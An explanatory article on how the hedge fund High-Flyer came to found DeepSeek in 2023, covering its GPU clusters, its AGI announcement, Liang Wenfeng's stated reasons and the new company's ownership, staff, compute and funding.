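# The founding of DeepSeek: High-Flyer's 2023 plan to pursue artificial general intelligence

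## High-Flyer and its computers before 2023

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou. It develops large language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and can then answer questions, write and code. Most of its models are open-weight, meaning anyone may download and run them. The company grew out of High-Flyer (幻方, Huanfang), a Hangzhou hedge fund group that Liang Wenfeng co-founded and controls. In April 2023 High-Flyer said it would set up an independent research group to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI able to do most intellectual work people can do. It named the group DeepSeek in May and incorporated it in July.

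By then High-Flyer had spent about 1.2 billion yuan (some $165 million) on two computing clusters, although its business was trading Chinese shares.

### A fund that ran on neural networks

A quantitative fund trades by mathematical and statistical models instead of managers' case-by-case judgement. High-Flyer's chief executive, Lu Zhengzhe, explained its version in a June 2020 interview, published in English in Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*. The fund fed its neural networks prices and trading volumes, macroeconomic figures, and "alternative" data from other sources. The networks predicted how each stock's price would move over a set period, the fund built a portfolio from the predictions, and other software placed the trades. Some products were fully invested in shares and moved with the market, while others used the same stock-picking model but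 cancelled out most of that movement with derivatives. Lu thought the method worked well in China because so many small investors there trade on emotion, which leaves patterns in prices and volumes.

High-Flyer's founders began experimenting with automated trading in 2008, as students at Zhejiang University. Accounts date the firm's founding to either 2015 or 2016, probably because the group has two fund-management companies. According to High-Flyer's website, Zhejiang High-Flyer Asset Management has operated under China's fund industry association since 2015, and Ningbo High-Flyer Quant Investment Management Partnership since 2016.

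According to its own timeline, High-Flyer first took a stock position based on a deep-learning model on 21 October 2016. Until then it had mostly used linear models and older machine-learning methods on ordinary processors. The new model ran on GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel. By the end of 2017, according to the timeline, almost all of the fund's strategies used AI models. Lu dated the full changeover to 2018 and some later accounts date it to 2021, so it was complete by 2021 and probably earlier.

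Lu said the fund managed more than 20 billion yuan in mid-2020. He thought its strategies could handle somewhat over 50 billion, because a fund's trades can make up only a limited share of the market's daily turnover. The fund reached 100 billion in 2021, according to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), an article centered on Liang's first public interview.

That was about twice Lu's estimate. In late December 2021 High-Flyer publicly apologised to investors after more than 100 of its products had fallen by over 10%. It said its models had timed trades poorly, and that it had taken in money too quickly and ended up with strategies that were too similar. In March 2022 it advised some clients who could not tolerate volatility to withdraw. By April 2023 it managed about 60 billion yuan. The 100 billion yuan often cited in accounts of DeepSeek's founding was its 2021 peak.

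### High-Flyer AI and its two clusters

In 2019 the group registered a separate research company, High-Flyer AI, which built a cluster called Fire-Flyer 1 (萤火一号). A cluster is a set of GPU servers on a fast network that can work on one job together. Fire-Flyer 1 began with 500 GPUs, grew to about 1,100, and cost around 200 million yuan. High-Flyer retired it after 18 months.

The Reuters reporter Eduardo Baptista, who reviewed the company's websites and posts, writes that all 1,100 cards were A100s, then Nvidia's most powerful data-centre GPU, and that they were running in 2020. This is doubtful for at least the first 500. Nvidia only announced the A100 in May 2020, and in the interview with Liang, Yu says High-Flyer got its A100s in 2021, among the first companies in the Asia-Pacific region to do so. In its timeline, High-Flyer calls them only "accelerator cards".

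Fire-Flyer 2 (萤火二号) cost 1 billion yuan. Most accounts say it had about 10,000 A100s and was completed in 2021, but a High-Flyer technical post lists 5,000 A100s in 625 servers as of 2022. The two figures probably describe different stages of the same cluster. High-Flyer records a later expansion that doubled the capacity of "Phase I", apparently in 2022, because the charity donations it reports for the year of the expansion match the fund's total for 2022. The usage figures for that year are consistent with this explanation. In a year, 5,000 GPUs can supply at most 43.8 million GPU-hours, and 10,000 can supply 87.6 million. High-Flyer reported 56.74 million at an average occupancy of at least 96%, which implies an average of roughly 6,700 GPUs. A cluster that doubled in size some time after the middle of the year would average about that number.

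So High-Flyer's computer seems to have reached 10,000 cards only after 2021. The fund may still have bought all the cards in 2021 and installed half of them later. When Yu said to Liang that the fund had stockpiled 10,000 that year, Liang did not object.

### How Fire-Flyer 2 cost half as much

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes how High-Flyer kept the price of its cluster down. It compares the cluster with one built from Nvidia DGX-A100s, ready-made servers with eight GPUs each.

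The A100 GPU comes in two forms. In a DGX server, eight A100s share a board and are connected by a fast link called NVLink. High-Flyer bought the PCIe form, which plugs into a standard expansion slot, and at first did without NVLink. Each of its servers had one network card, compared with nine in a DGX, and a quarter of the memory. Each GPU ran at about 83% of the speed of its DGX counterpart on matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work of training, and the server cost 60% as much. The slower communication between GPUs seemed acceptable in 2021, since most popular models then had under a billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) and needed little memory.

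High-Flyer also saved on the network. Its switches had 40 ports each, and two layers of them could support at most 800 connections, too few for Fire-Flyer 2's roughly 1,250 GPU servers and nearly 200 storage servers. High-Flyer built two zones of about 600 GPU servers each instead of adding a third layer of switches, the usual remedy. It ran a few cables between the zones and connected every storage server to both. Its scheduling software let only one job at a time span the two zones.

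Cheap hardware then needed better software. When many GPUs train one model, each works through its own share of the data and calculates its own corrections to the parameters. The GPUs must add these corrections together before they can move on. Nvidia's standard library for this, NCCL, passes the data from GPU to GPU in a ring, which is slow without NVLink. High-Flyer wrote a replacement, hfreduce, that works as follows:

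1. Each GPU copies its corrections into the server's main memory.
2. The server's ordinary processor adds up the eight sets.
3. The servers combine their totals over the network, along a tree-shaped route.
4. Each server copies the final sum back to its GPUs.

The data crosses each expansion slot once in each direction, which is about half the traffic of the ring, and the GPUs' computing cores stay free meanwhile. In tests on 16 to 1,440 GPUs, hfreduce moved 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for NCCL. An image-recognition model trained in about half the time.

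The last component, a file system called 3FS, supplies the GPUs with data. It splits files into chunks across 180 storage servers and reached a reading speed of 8 terabytes per second, close to the hardware's limit of 9. Storage traffic shares a network with GPU traffic, which avoids the need for a second network but can cause congestion when many servers send data to one machine at once. To limit this, a storage server sends its data only after the receiving machine signals that it has room.

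An and colleagues give the following costs, in relative units:

| | Fire-Flyer 2 | Same servers, three-layer network | DGX-A100 cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 122 | 200 | 1,320 |
| Network price | 350 | 600 | 4,000 |
| Server price | 11,250 | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Total price | 11,600 | 11,850 | 23,000 |

The hardware cost about half as much as a DGX cluster would have. Roughly two thirds of the saving came from cheaper servers, and nearly all the rest from needing far fewer network connections. The two-zone layout accounts for only 250 of the 11,400 units saved. Because the GPUs were slower, the cost per unit of calculation fell by only about 40%. The hardware totals exclude the pay of several dozen developers, which An and colleagues call a fraction of the cost of the servers. Each server drew 2,500 watts, 40% less than the 4,200 a DGX drew. All these figures come from the people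 who built and ran the cluster.

A worked example, purely as an illustration, gives a sense of the scale. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known large language model of 2020, took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations to train. An A100 can do at most 312 × 10¹² operations per second (312 teraFLOP/s). If 10,000 of them sustained 40% of that peak, the cluster would do

10,000 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations per second,

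and would finish GPT-3's training in about 252,000 seconds, or just under three days.

The 40% is a plausible assumption. An and colleagues timed a 13-billion-parameter language model on 512 of the GPUs, and by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per word fragment, their timing comes to about 42% of peak. But efficiency drops as a job spreads over more GPUs, and they report no training run on close to 10,000 of them. At the same 40%, 512 GPUs would need about 57 days.

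### Why a fund bought 10,000 GPUs

Liang told Yu in May 2023 that the collection had grown gradually, from a single card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. He said the main reason was curiosity about the limits of AI, and that for investing alone, "just a few cards would be enough." He compared the purchase to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play. He added that after GPT-3 in 2020, it was clear that progress would take a lot of computing power.

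Lu's account from three years earlier and High-Flyer's descriptions of its computing are hard to reconcile with "a few cards". In the interview that Pekingnology translated, Lu said the fund's trading models had outgrown general-purpose computers, and that its new cluster could train models that had been out of reach and sped up strategy development. In its timeline, High-Flyer also gives a shortage of computing power for its models as the reason for building at scale, and on its website it presents Fire-Flyer 2 as a tool for its quantitative researchers.

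Lu was explaining the fund's edge to potential investors, while Liang was addressing researchers he wanted to recruit and potential backers. But Lu was also describing a cluster roughly a tenth the size of Fire-Flyer 2, so both accounts can be partly true. Trading probably justified the first cluster, but it is much less clear that it justified all of the second.

Some evidence suggests that High-Flyer had spare capacity. In April 2022 it was inviting applications for accounts on Fire-Flyer 2, according to its public how-to post *开始使用 hfai* (2022). In the year of the expansion, it gave 15.33 million idle GPU-hours, 27% of the total, to research support, equivalent to about 1,750 GPUs running all year. High-Flyer has not published how the other 73% was divided between trading and its own AI research. Those figures would be better evidence on the question than any interview.

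Publicity is another possible motive. Yu raised the suspicion that a quantitative fund talks about AI to attract attention, and Liang replied that High-Flyer no longer raised much money from the public. That answer is fair for 2023 but weaker for 2021, when the fund had just grown about fivefold and its chief executive had been listing its computers among its main advantages over competitors. Liang also said that old Nvidia cards sell well second-hand, which made the purchase less risky than its price suggests.

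An and colleagues write that High-Flyer designed its 2021 machine mainly for smaller networks, so it almost certainly did not build the machine specifically for large language models. The designers left room for NVLink connections between pairs of cards, and added them only once language models created the need. High-Flyer began working on software for language models somewhat before the public excitement about them. In *haiscale*, a post on High-Flyer's technical blog, 小杞 (2022) presented tools for splitting a model across many GPUs and tested them on GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from OpenAI. The post is dated 6 December, six days after the release of ChatGPT, so most of the work must predate the release.

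The timing of the purchase mattered more than the motive because in September 2022, as Baptista reports, Washington banned exports of the A100 and the newer H100 to China. After that, a Chinese company that wanted a cluster like Fire-Flyer 2 had to use weaker chips or get around the rules. High-Flyer already had its cluster, and DeepSeek would later train its models on it. Yu cites a count by the Chinese outlet Caijing Eleven, according to which no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs. Yu also repeats the common belief that training a large model from scratch required at least 10,000 A100s. That figure seems too high for a single model the size of GPT-3, which several hundred GPUs could train in a couple of months. However, a research group needs many more training runs than the one it publishes, and a large stock of GPUs makes them possible.

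Baptista writes that both clusters were running long before the export controls. If the above reading of the usage figures is correct, this is true of only the first half of Fire-Flyer 2. The second half started running in the same year as the controls, perhaps only shortly before them. Neither Liang nor Lu mentioned export controls as a reason for buying, so High-Flyer seems to have been more lucky than far-sighted.

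## The April 2023 announcement and the reasons given for it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Chinese companies soon followed with their own chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie Bot in March 2023 and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen in April. 毛, 解 and 唐 (2023), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, described AI developers as racing to release and update similar products. Shares in the software company Wondershare rose 159.5% in the first quarter of 2023 during a boom in ChatGPT-themed stocks, according to *搭上AI“快车” 私募大佬收益颇丰* (王, 2023), an article on hedge funds' holdings.

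Yu writes that by May, many start-ups were already changing direction or retreating because the large companies had entered the field. High-Flyer, which had no chatbot and no customers for one, announced its entry during this period.

### "High-Flyer's new journey"

High-Flyer published its plan on the messaging app WeChat under the title "幻方新征程" ("High-Flyer's new journey"). *量化巨头发力AI研究* (2023), by the reporter who covered the boom in AI shares, also quotes the statement at length. High-Flyer wrote that "we may be on the eve of the greatest transformation of this era". It said that astonishing intelligence had emerged for the first time, seventy years after AI began.

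The company then described its own part in this story, saying that it had set out eight years earlier to change investing with technology and had succeeded. It said it would now go "beyond investing" and take on a larger problem, and that it had put a large part of its revenue into AI for years. *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks* (Xu, 2023), an English report for the financial news service Yicai, has "most of its revenue", but the Chinese phrase (一大部分) means only "a large part", so "most" is probably a mistranslation.

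High-Flyer made the commitment in one sentence, saying it would concentrate its resources, devote itself fully to AI that serves the common interests of all humanity, set up a new independent research group and, in Baptista's translation, "explore the essence of AGI". It promised full and sustained investment, and said it would take the longest possible view and do nothing mediocre. OpenAI had for years described its mission as making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and High-Flyer may well have had that wording in mind.

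Xu dates the announcement to Friday 14 April 2023, while Yu dates it to 11 April. The 14th is more likely, because Xu was writing three days afterwards and Yu's article came out more than five weeks later. The reaction also fits the 14th, since High-Flyer was denying rumours by that Sunday and the press covered them on the Monday and Tuesday.

Yu says that on 11 April High-Flyer quoted advice from the French film director François Truffaut to young film-makers: "Be insanely ambitious, and insanely sincere." Yu's English translator could not confirm that Truffaut ever said it. Neither Xu nor 王 mentions the quotation, but both describe a single statement, so it seems simpler to suppose that Yu got the day wrong than that there were two posts.

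### The rumour about trading

Many readers thought the statement meant that High-Flyer planned to use AGI to trade shares, and some predicted that fund managers would soon be out of work. Lu Zhengzhe, who ran the fund, replied on his WeChat feed on 16 April. "AGI will not be used for trading stocks," he wrote, calling it "much more useful and valuable" than that. Someone at High-Flyer told Xu that the company was planning independent research on large models that had "nothing to do with finance". Wang got a similar answer and was also told that High-Flyer would keep investing as much in its fund business as before.

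The rumour reached the foreign trade press anyway. Hedgeweek's *Chinese quant scotches AI stock trading rumours* reported that High-Flyer had to deny that it would sack its fund managers and let AGI do the trading.

The rumour was strange because High-Flyer's neural networks had been choosing its shares for years, and its website still introduced it as a hedge fund that invests with AI. Its competitors worked in much the same way. According to 王, the fund Yinnuo (因诺) began developing AI models in 2016 and was using them across its main products by the end of 2018, and Ubiquant (九坤) built an AI laboratory and a computing cluster soon afterwards. One large quantitative firm was offering AI recruits between 500,000 and 2 million yuan a year. Trading shares with AI was therefore ordinary in this sector, and the new part of High-Flyer's plan was unrelated to shares.

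### Liang's case for AGI

Liang gave his reasons in the interview with Yu, which appeared on 23 May. He began by saying that many of the firm's original team had worked on AI and had tried several fields before succeeding in finance. AGI was probably one of the hardest things they could do next, he said, so for them the question was "how, not why". This explains why the project appealed to them but gives little reason to think it would work.

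He argued for starting with language models because human intelligence may be essentially linguistic. Someone who believes they are thinking, he said, may really be "weaving language" in their head. If so, a system that masters language could come to think roughly as people do, and human-like AGI could emerge from large language models. He thought these models already had early traits of AGI. High-Flyer would build them first and add vision later.

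The strong form of this conjecture is doubtful. Some people who lose most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems, so at least some human thinking does not seem to need language. But Liang's plan does not depend on the strong form. People have written down a great deal of what they know and how they reason, and a network that learns to predict such text might gain general abilities even if human thinking does not always need language. Liang also presented the conjecture as something to test, and when asked what excited him most, he said it was finding out whether it was true.

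The research would begin with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Liang wanted both to reproduce the model and to study it, and he considered research the more expensive of the two. He said a company could copy a model in a few training runs using published papers and open code, or by adjusting an existing model, while research required many experiments and comparisons, and so more computing power and better people. He may have made copying sound too easy, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, design or training data, and anyone who wanted to match it had to work out a good deal themselves.

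Liang also ruled out building applications, at least at first, and ruled out specialised models for particular industries, including finance. He expected both large companies and start-ups to have their own language models by 2024 at the latest, because OpenAI had shown the way and much of the method was public. He thought nobody would quickly gain an overwhelming technical lead. He also expected applications to become easier to build and thought a start-up could enter that business at any time in the next 20 years, so a group that did research first would lose little by waiting.

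If everyone was going to have a language model within a year or so, owning one would not be worth much, and the group would need some other way to earn back its costs. Liang more or less accepted this. He said he probably could not find a commercial reason if he had to. In the Chinese text, quoted by Xinmin Weekly (2025), he explains that it does not pay (划不来), because basic research returns so little for what it costs. He believed that OpenAI's early backers had not been thinking about returns either.

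Finally, he said High-Flyer hoped to share most of its training results publicly, so that even a small app could use large models cheaply and a few people or companies would not monopolise them. Large companies might tie their models to their own platforms, he said, but High-Flyer's would be open. He thought openness was compatible with some commercial activity, which leaves more room for revenue than his remark about commercial reasons suggests. He did not say whether "training results" meant the models or only the findings.

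Liang seems to have given the same account since. According to a transcript on the Chinese finance site Gelonghui, which neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed, he told investors in 2026 that he had not started the company to make money or to go public. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) also describes him as pursuing an ultimate goal over short-term gains. His consistency lends the account some support, but a founder's statements about his own motives are weak evidence, even when repeated.

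### Other explanations

The timing of the announcement raises the suspicion that it was meant as publicity. High-Flyer made it during a boom in AI shares, after bad losses and with assets well below their peak, and wrote it in very grand terms. Liang answered that the fund no longer raised much money from the public, but only his word supports this.

High-Flyer's behaviour that week is better evidence. A fund that wanted to attract investors would have had good reason to let them believe that AGI would soon improve its returns, but Lu publicly told them the opposite within days. Liang also told Yu how to distinguish believers in AI from speculators. He said believers were there before the excitement and will be there after it, and that they buy GPUs in bulk, while speculators rent them for a short time. This test favours Liang, who had 10,000 GPUs, but it is reasonable, and High-Flyer had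 bought them before ChatGPT existed.

High-Flyer wanted attention from recruits and backers, whom Liang was addressing when he broke more than a decade of public silence. The statement and the interview were partly publicity, apparently for the research group.

Language models had some obvious uses in finance. 毛 and colleagues thought generative AI could extract useful information from news reports and social media, and High-Flyer already fed its trading models various kinds of "alternative" data. Xu reports that some institutional investors were using ChatGPT for market analysis.

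Professionals were much less hopeful about letting such a model choose shares. In interviews with the China Securities Journal (2023) two weeks before the announcement, one said that most market information, perhaps 99%, is noise, and that a strategy fitted to all of it might not work at all. Another thought a language model could explain how investors had priced the chemical industry, because analysts had written about that many times, but could not determine whether a particular share was a good buy. That July, *A.I. bull at the world’s biggest hedge fund warns about using chatbots* (Taylor, 2023) reported that Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer of Bridgewater, was optimistic about AI in general but called picking stocks with chatbots "a hopeless path".

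Trading is unlikely to have been High-Flyer's main reason for pursuing AGI. A fund that wanted a program to read the news could have adapted a small existing model for far less money than it would take to reproduce GPT-4 or look for AGI. Software or ideas from the research could still have helped the fund, and High-Flyer's denials did not exclude this. Lu ruled out trading with AGI, which did not exist, and Liang told Yu only that the large models were not "directly" related to finance.

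There is more evidence for the explanation that High-Flyer wanted a way out of a harder market. *量化私募“狂飙” 遭遇离职潮*, published eleven days before the statement, describes a crowded business in which funds found it increasingly hard to beat the market (杨 and 王, 2023). Key researchers had just left several quantitative funds that each managed over 10 billion yuan. High-Flyer had also shrunk since 2021. Its promise to concentrate its resources on AI and go beyond investing reads as if it were leaving its old business, and is hard to reconcile with the assurance that the fund would get as much investment as before.

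Yet High-Flyer did not leave quantitative trading. It still had a large business, and more than nine in ten of the largest Chinese quantitative funds made money in the first eight months of 2023. Outsiders at first took DeepSeek for a side project, according to Fortune (2025), which would be odd if High-Flyer was moving its whole business there. The official probes of quantitative trading that year cannot explain the decision either, because DeepSeek already existed when regulators were questioning brokers about their quantitative clients in the weeks before 21 September, according to Reuters' *China scrutinizes quant strategies as market weakness stokes public anger* (2023).

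A weaker version of this explanation is more convincing. If Lu's 2020 estimate of how much money the fund's strategies could handle was still roughly right in 2023, the fund was already at capacity, and more researchers and GPUs would have added little to its profits. High-Flyer could then put them into AGI research without giving up much. This would not explain why it chose AGI over another use for the money or over paying its owners more. Liang's own explanation for that, curiosity, is probably the best available. ChatGPT most likely determined the timing. High-Flyer's language-model software predated ChatGPT, but Liang said hiring for the new group began at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular.

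### What High-Flyer left open

Neither High-Flyer nor Liang defined AGI. Yu wrote that DeepSeek was aiming for "real human-level" AI, and Liang spoke of AGI as human-like, but he did not say which human abilities he meant or how anyone would measure them. For comparison, Baptista quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks. People can dispute that definition, but they can also check whether a system meets it. Without a definition, nobody could say how far High-Flyer had to go, or what result would count against Liang's conjecture that language models lead to AGI. The vagueness was also useful to a research group, since almost any work on large models could count as progress.

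Liang did not mention safety, misuse or human control of advanced AI in the interview, and Yu did not ask about them. Press accounts of the April statement do not mention them either. These subjects were already being publicly discussed at the time. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. On 11 April China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI.

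The omission matters more because of the plan to share results. A developer cannot take back a model it has released for anyone to download, and it has little control over how people use or alter it. Liang argued for openness on the grounds of price and monopoly. He may also have had views on the risks, but he did not include them in the case for building AGI. High-Flyer promised to serve all of humanity but did not explain how it would keep that promise.

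High-Flyer also did not explain how the new group would be "independent" while the fund paid for it and lent it staff.

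## How the new company was set up and what passed to it

By August 2023 DeepSeek was registered as a company with its own shareholders, but it still relied on High-Flyer for staff, computers, software and money. The terms of that help do not seem to be public.

### From a name to a company

High-Flyer named its research group DeepSeek (深度求索) in May 2023. That month, Liang told Yu that "we've created a new company called DeepSeek", but the Hangzhou company that now has the name did not yet exist. He probably meant a Beijing company with almost the same name. *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), a compilation of Chinese company records by the American contractor Exovera, dates the Beijing company's registration to 16 May, a week before the interview appeared.

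The Hangzhou company was set up on 17 July, two months after the Beijing company. It now owns all of the Beijing company, but someone else must have owned it for those two months. Exovera does not name that owner.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Registered capital |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Registration of Beijing DeepSeek | 10 million yuan |
| 17 July | Registration of Hangzhou DeepSeek | 1 million yuan |
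| 24 July | Registration of Ningbo Chengpu (宁波程普), a small management company | 30,000 yuan |
| 26 July | Registration of Ningbo Chengxin Rouzhao (宁波程信柔兆), a partnership | 6 million yuan |
| 31 July | Registration of Ningbo Cheng'en (宁波程恩), a partnership | not listed |
| August | Change of shareholder and capital at Hangzhou DeepSeek | 10 million yuan |

This sequence explains why sources disagree about when DeepSeek began. Fortune (2025) and the machine-written digest of Caixin's *How China's Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025) date its creation to May, when High-Flyer set the group apart and named it. Accounts based on company records give 17 July, which is the right date for the legal entity.

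### Who owned DeepSeek

东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026) gives the Hangzhou company's capital in July 2023 as 1 million yuan. The company's first shareholder is uncertain. Ningbo Cheng'en, the main shareholder since August 2023, was founded two weeks after DeepSeek, so it cannot have been the first. Exovera repeats a report that Ningbo High-Flyer Investment Management, one of the fund group's companies, established DeepSeek. If that company also held the first shares, DeepSeek was a true subsidiary of High-Flyer for about two weeks.

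In August DeepSeek raised its capital to 10 million yuan. Cheng'en held 9.9 million yuan (99%) and Liang held 100,000 yuan (1%). This split lasted until April 2026, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital*. Cheng'en was still the largest shareholder that November, with 49.7%, according to 中华网's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026).

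Cheng'en is a limited partnership, in which one partner manages the business, however small its share, and the others mainly contribute money. Its managing partner is Chengpu, which holds 0.1%. Liang holds 50.1% directly, and Chengxin Rouzhao holds the other 49.8%. Chengxin Rouzhao, which Chengpu also manages, belongs to Liang and several colleagues from High-Flyer, including Zheng Dawei and Chen Zhe. The partnerships gave Liang's colleagues a share in DeepSeek without dividing the votes, because whoever controls Chengpu, a company with 30,000 yuan in capital, controls how Cheng'en votes.

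Exovera lists DeepSeek among the holdings of the Zhejiang High-Flyer group, with a share of 84.29%. This looks like evidence that the fund owns DeepSeek, but the figure is almost certainly Liang's personal interest under the wrong heading. The same list has 68.21% for both Chengpu and Chengxin Rouzhao. If Liang holds that much of each, his total interest in DeepSeek comes to

1% + 99% × (50.1% + 49.9% × 68.21%) ≈ 84.3%.

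WireScreen, a database of Chinese companies, also lists Liang's stake as 84% and describes DeepSeek as controlled by Liang and his partners from High-Flyer.

DeepSeek's shares belong to Liang and his colleagues, although many accounts say that High-Flyer owns the company, including Fortune (2026), which names Zhejiang High-Flyer Asset Management as the owner. Because High-Flyer doesn't hold the shares, it has no claim on DeepSeek's profits or on the proceeds of a sale, as a parent company would. If High-Flyer failed, its creditors could not sell DeepSeek to recover their money. High-Flyer's clients would have no claim on DeepSeek even if High-Flyer owned it, because they own units in its funds, not shares in the firm that manages them.

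WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) distinguishes registered ownership, economic interest traced through intermediate companies, and voting control. After DeepSeek's first weeks in 2023, High-Flyer was not one of its registered owners, but Liang controlled both companies. Baptista reports from corporate records that he has a 55% stake in High-Flyer and 99% of its voting rights, with other executives holding the remaining shares. High-Flyer could therefore support DeepSeek as if it were a subsidiary.

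This arrangement may have favoured Liang over the other partners. If he owned 55% of High-Flyer, as Baptista reports, the others bore 45% of what it spent on DeepSeek but held only about 16% of the new company. But Baptista does not specify which of the group's companies the 55% refers to, and Exovera's list suggests that Liang held 76% and 85% of the two fund managers. With those stakes, the imbalance would be small or absent.

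### Staff

Liang said hiring began at the end of 2022, several months before DeepSeek existed, so the first recruits must have joined High-Flyer or one of its companies. The initial team was in place by May 2023, and Liang told Yu that High-Flyer would second some of its own people because the new group was short of staff. He did not say how many, or whether they would go back.

Company records are little help in counting DeepSeek's staff. The Hangzhou company had four employees enrolled in social insurance in 2023 and 46 in 2025, according to 东方财富网. Exovera, using records from around January 2025, lists four in Hangzhou and 14 in Beijing, but puts DeepSeek's research staff at 139. Most of the researchers must have been insured through another employer. High-Flyer's companies are an obvious possibility, though Chinese firms also use outside agencies for this.

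Other records show that DeepSeek and Zhejiang High-Flyer worked closely together. Their registered offices were in the same Hangzhou office complex, DeepSeek's on the 12th floor and Zhejiang High-Flyer's on the 14th, and they gave the registry the same telephone number. By January 2025, Wang Miaojun, head of compliance at High-Flyer's Ningbo fund manager, was also DeepSeek's supervisor, the officer who checks on a Chinese company's directors.

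High-Flyer's hiring policy also passed to DeepSeek. Liang told Yu that recent graduates and people one or two years out of university filled most of High-Flyer's core technical jobs. He thought experienced people tend to answer a question from habit, while inexperienced ones keep trying until they find a solution that suits the problem. He would have hired experienced people for a short-term goal, but for a long-term one he cared more about basic ability, creativity and enthusiasm. He saw no need to recruit from American laboratories.

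DeepSeek seems to have followed this policy. Guo Daya, the first author of the paper on its first model, DeepSeek Coder, received a doctorate in 2023. The second author, Zhu Qihao, was still a doctoral student at Peking University. Exovera reports that DeepSeek may reject applicants with more than eight years' experience. Liang described a less strict policy, in which High-Flyer did not deliberately avoid experienced people.

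It is harder to establish how many of the early model-builders came from High-Flyer. Bi Xiao is listed first on the paper about the general model DeepSeek LLM and second on the Fire-Flyer 2 paper, and Liang and several others also appear on both. However, the Fire-Flyer paper dates from 2024, so someone who joined DeepSeek in 2023 could have contributed to it without working for the fund. Baptista found that High-Flyer owns patents related to clusters for training AI models. Comparing the inventors on patents filed before 2023 with the names on DeepSeek's first papers would be a better test.

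### Computers

DeepSeek used High-Flyer's cluster, Fire-Flyer 2. *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes training on A100 servers with eight GPUs each and NVLink bridges joining the cards in pairs. Fire-Flyer 2 had the same unusual layout after its designers adapted it for language models. The training also used a second cluster, made up of H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the export controls. Fire-Flyer 2 contained only A100s, so somebody had bought the H800s more recently, but the paper does not identify the buyer.

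High-Flyer probably kept Fire-Flyer 2 and let DeepSeek use it, as there is no sign that ownership was transferred in 2023. DeepSeek's capital was 1% of what the cluster had cost, so it would have needed a large loan or a gift to acquire it. The English introduction to Yu's second interview with Liang, from July 2024, describes DeepSeek as having access to High-Flyer's clusters, which suggests that it was borrowing them. Exovera described Fire-Flyer 2 as High-Flyer's platform as late as January 2025. It is unknown whether High-Flyer charged DeepSeek for using the cluster.

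A rough calculation shows how much this access was worth. The largest of DeepSeek's first models had 67 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). By the same rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about

6 × 67 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² ≈ 8 × 10²³ operations.

At 40% of an A100's peak speed, this is about 1.8 million GPU-hours, or a little over a week on 10,000 GPUs. The final training run of the new company's biggest model would have used about 12% of the idle GPU-hours that High-Flyer reported giving to research in one year. Experiments and failed runs would have added a good deal to that, but DeepSeek could plausibly have started on the fund's spare capacity alone.

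### Software

The best-documented transfer is that of HAI-LLM, a program for training language models on many GPUs. The papers on DeepSeek Coder and DeepSeek LLM both name it as the models' training framework and cite High-Flyer (2023) as its source.

A model with 67 billion parameters does not fit on one GPU, so HAI-LLM has to divide the work. It does this in several ways at once:

- Different groups of GPUs process different batches of text.
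- Within a group, several GPUs share the arithmetic of a single layer.
- Other GPUs hold later layers and receive the results from earlier ones, as on an assembly line.
- GPUs also divide up the optimizer's records, which are the running averages that determine how far to adjust each parameter.

HAI-LLM also saved the state of the model every five minutes, so a hardware failure would erase at most five minutes of training. Much of this followed Megatron, Nvidia's published software for the same job. High-Flyer had released tools for splitting models in December 2022, and HAI-LLM probably grew out of that work, although the papers do not describe its history.

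In May 2024 DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model still cited High-Flyer as the source of HAI-LLM but described it as the work of "our engineers". That could mean the programmers had moved to DeepSeek, or that the people involved paid little attention to which company they belonged to. Neither paper mentions a sale or licence.

### Money

Yu asked where the research money would come from. Liang said that High-Flyer, "as one of our funders", had an adequate research budget. He added that the fund gave several hundred million yuan a year to charity and could redirect some of it if necessary. It is unclear whether the fund ever did so.

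Liang had also approached venture capital firms. He said many were wary of funding research because they needed to sell their stakes eventually and wanted a commercial product as soon as possible. He concluded that a company that put research first would struggle to raise money from them, but he thought DeepSeek's computing power and engineers already gave it half of what it needed to compete.

DeepSeek seems to have had no funder besides High-Flyer before 2026, although his phrase "one of our funders" suggests that there were others. The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* reports that all of DeepSeek's funding until then came from High-Flyer's balance sheet.

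Baptista could not establish how much High-Flyer had invested in DeepSeek, and the registered capital does not indicate the amount. Yu estimated that a company needed 50 million yuan to start work on large models and about 10 million for each training run, so DeepSeek's entire registered capital would have paid for one run. The rest of High-Flyer's support must have taken some other form, such as loans, payments for services, or bills that High-Flyer paid directly. Each form would have affected the fund's other owners differently. For example, a loan would have left them with a claim on DeepSeek, while free use of the cluster would not.

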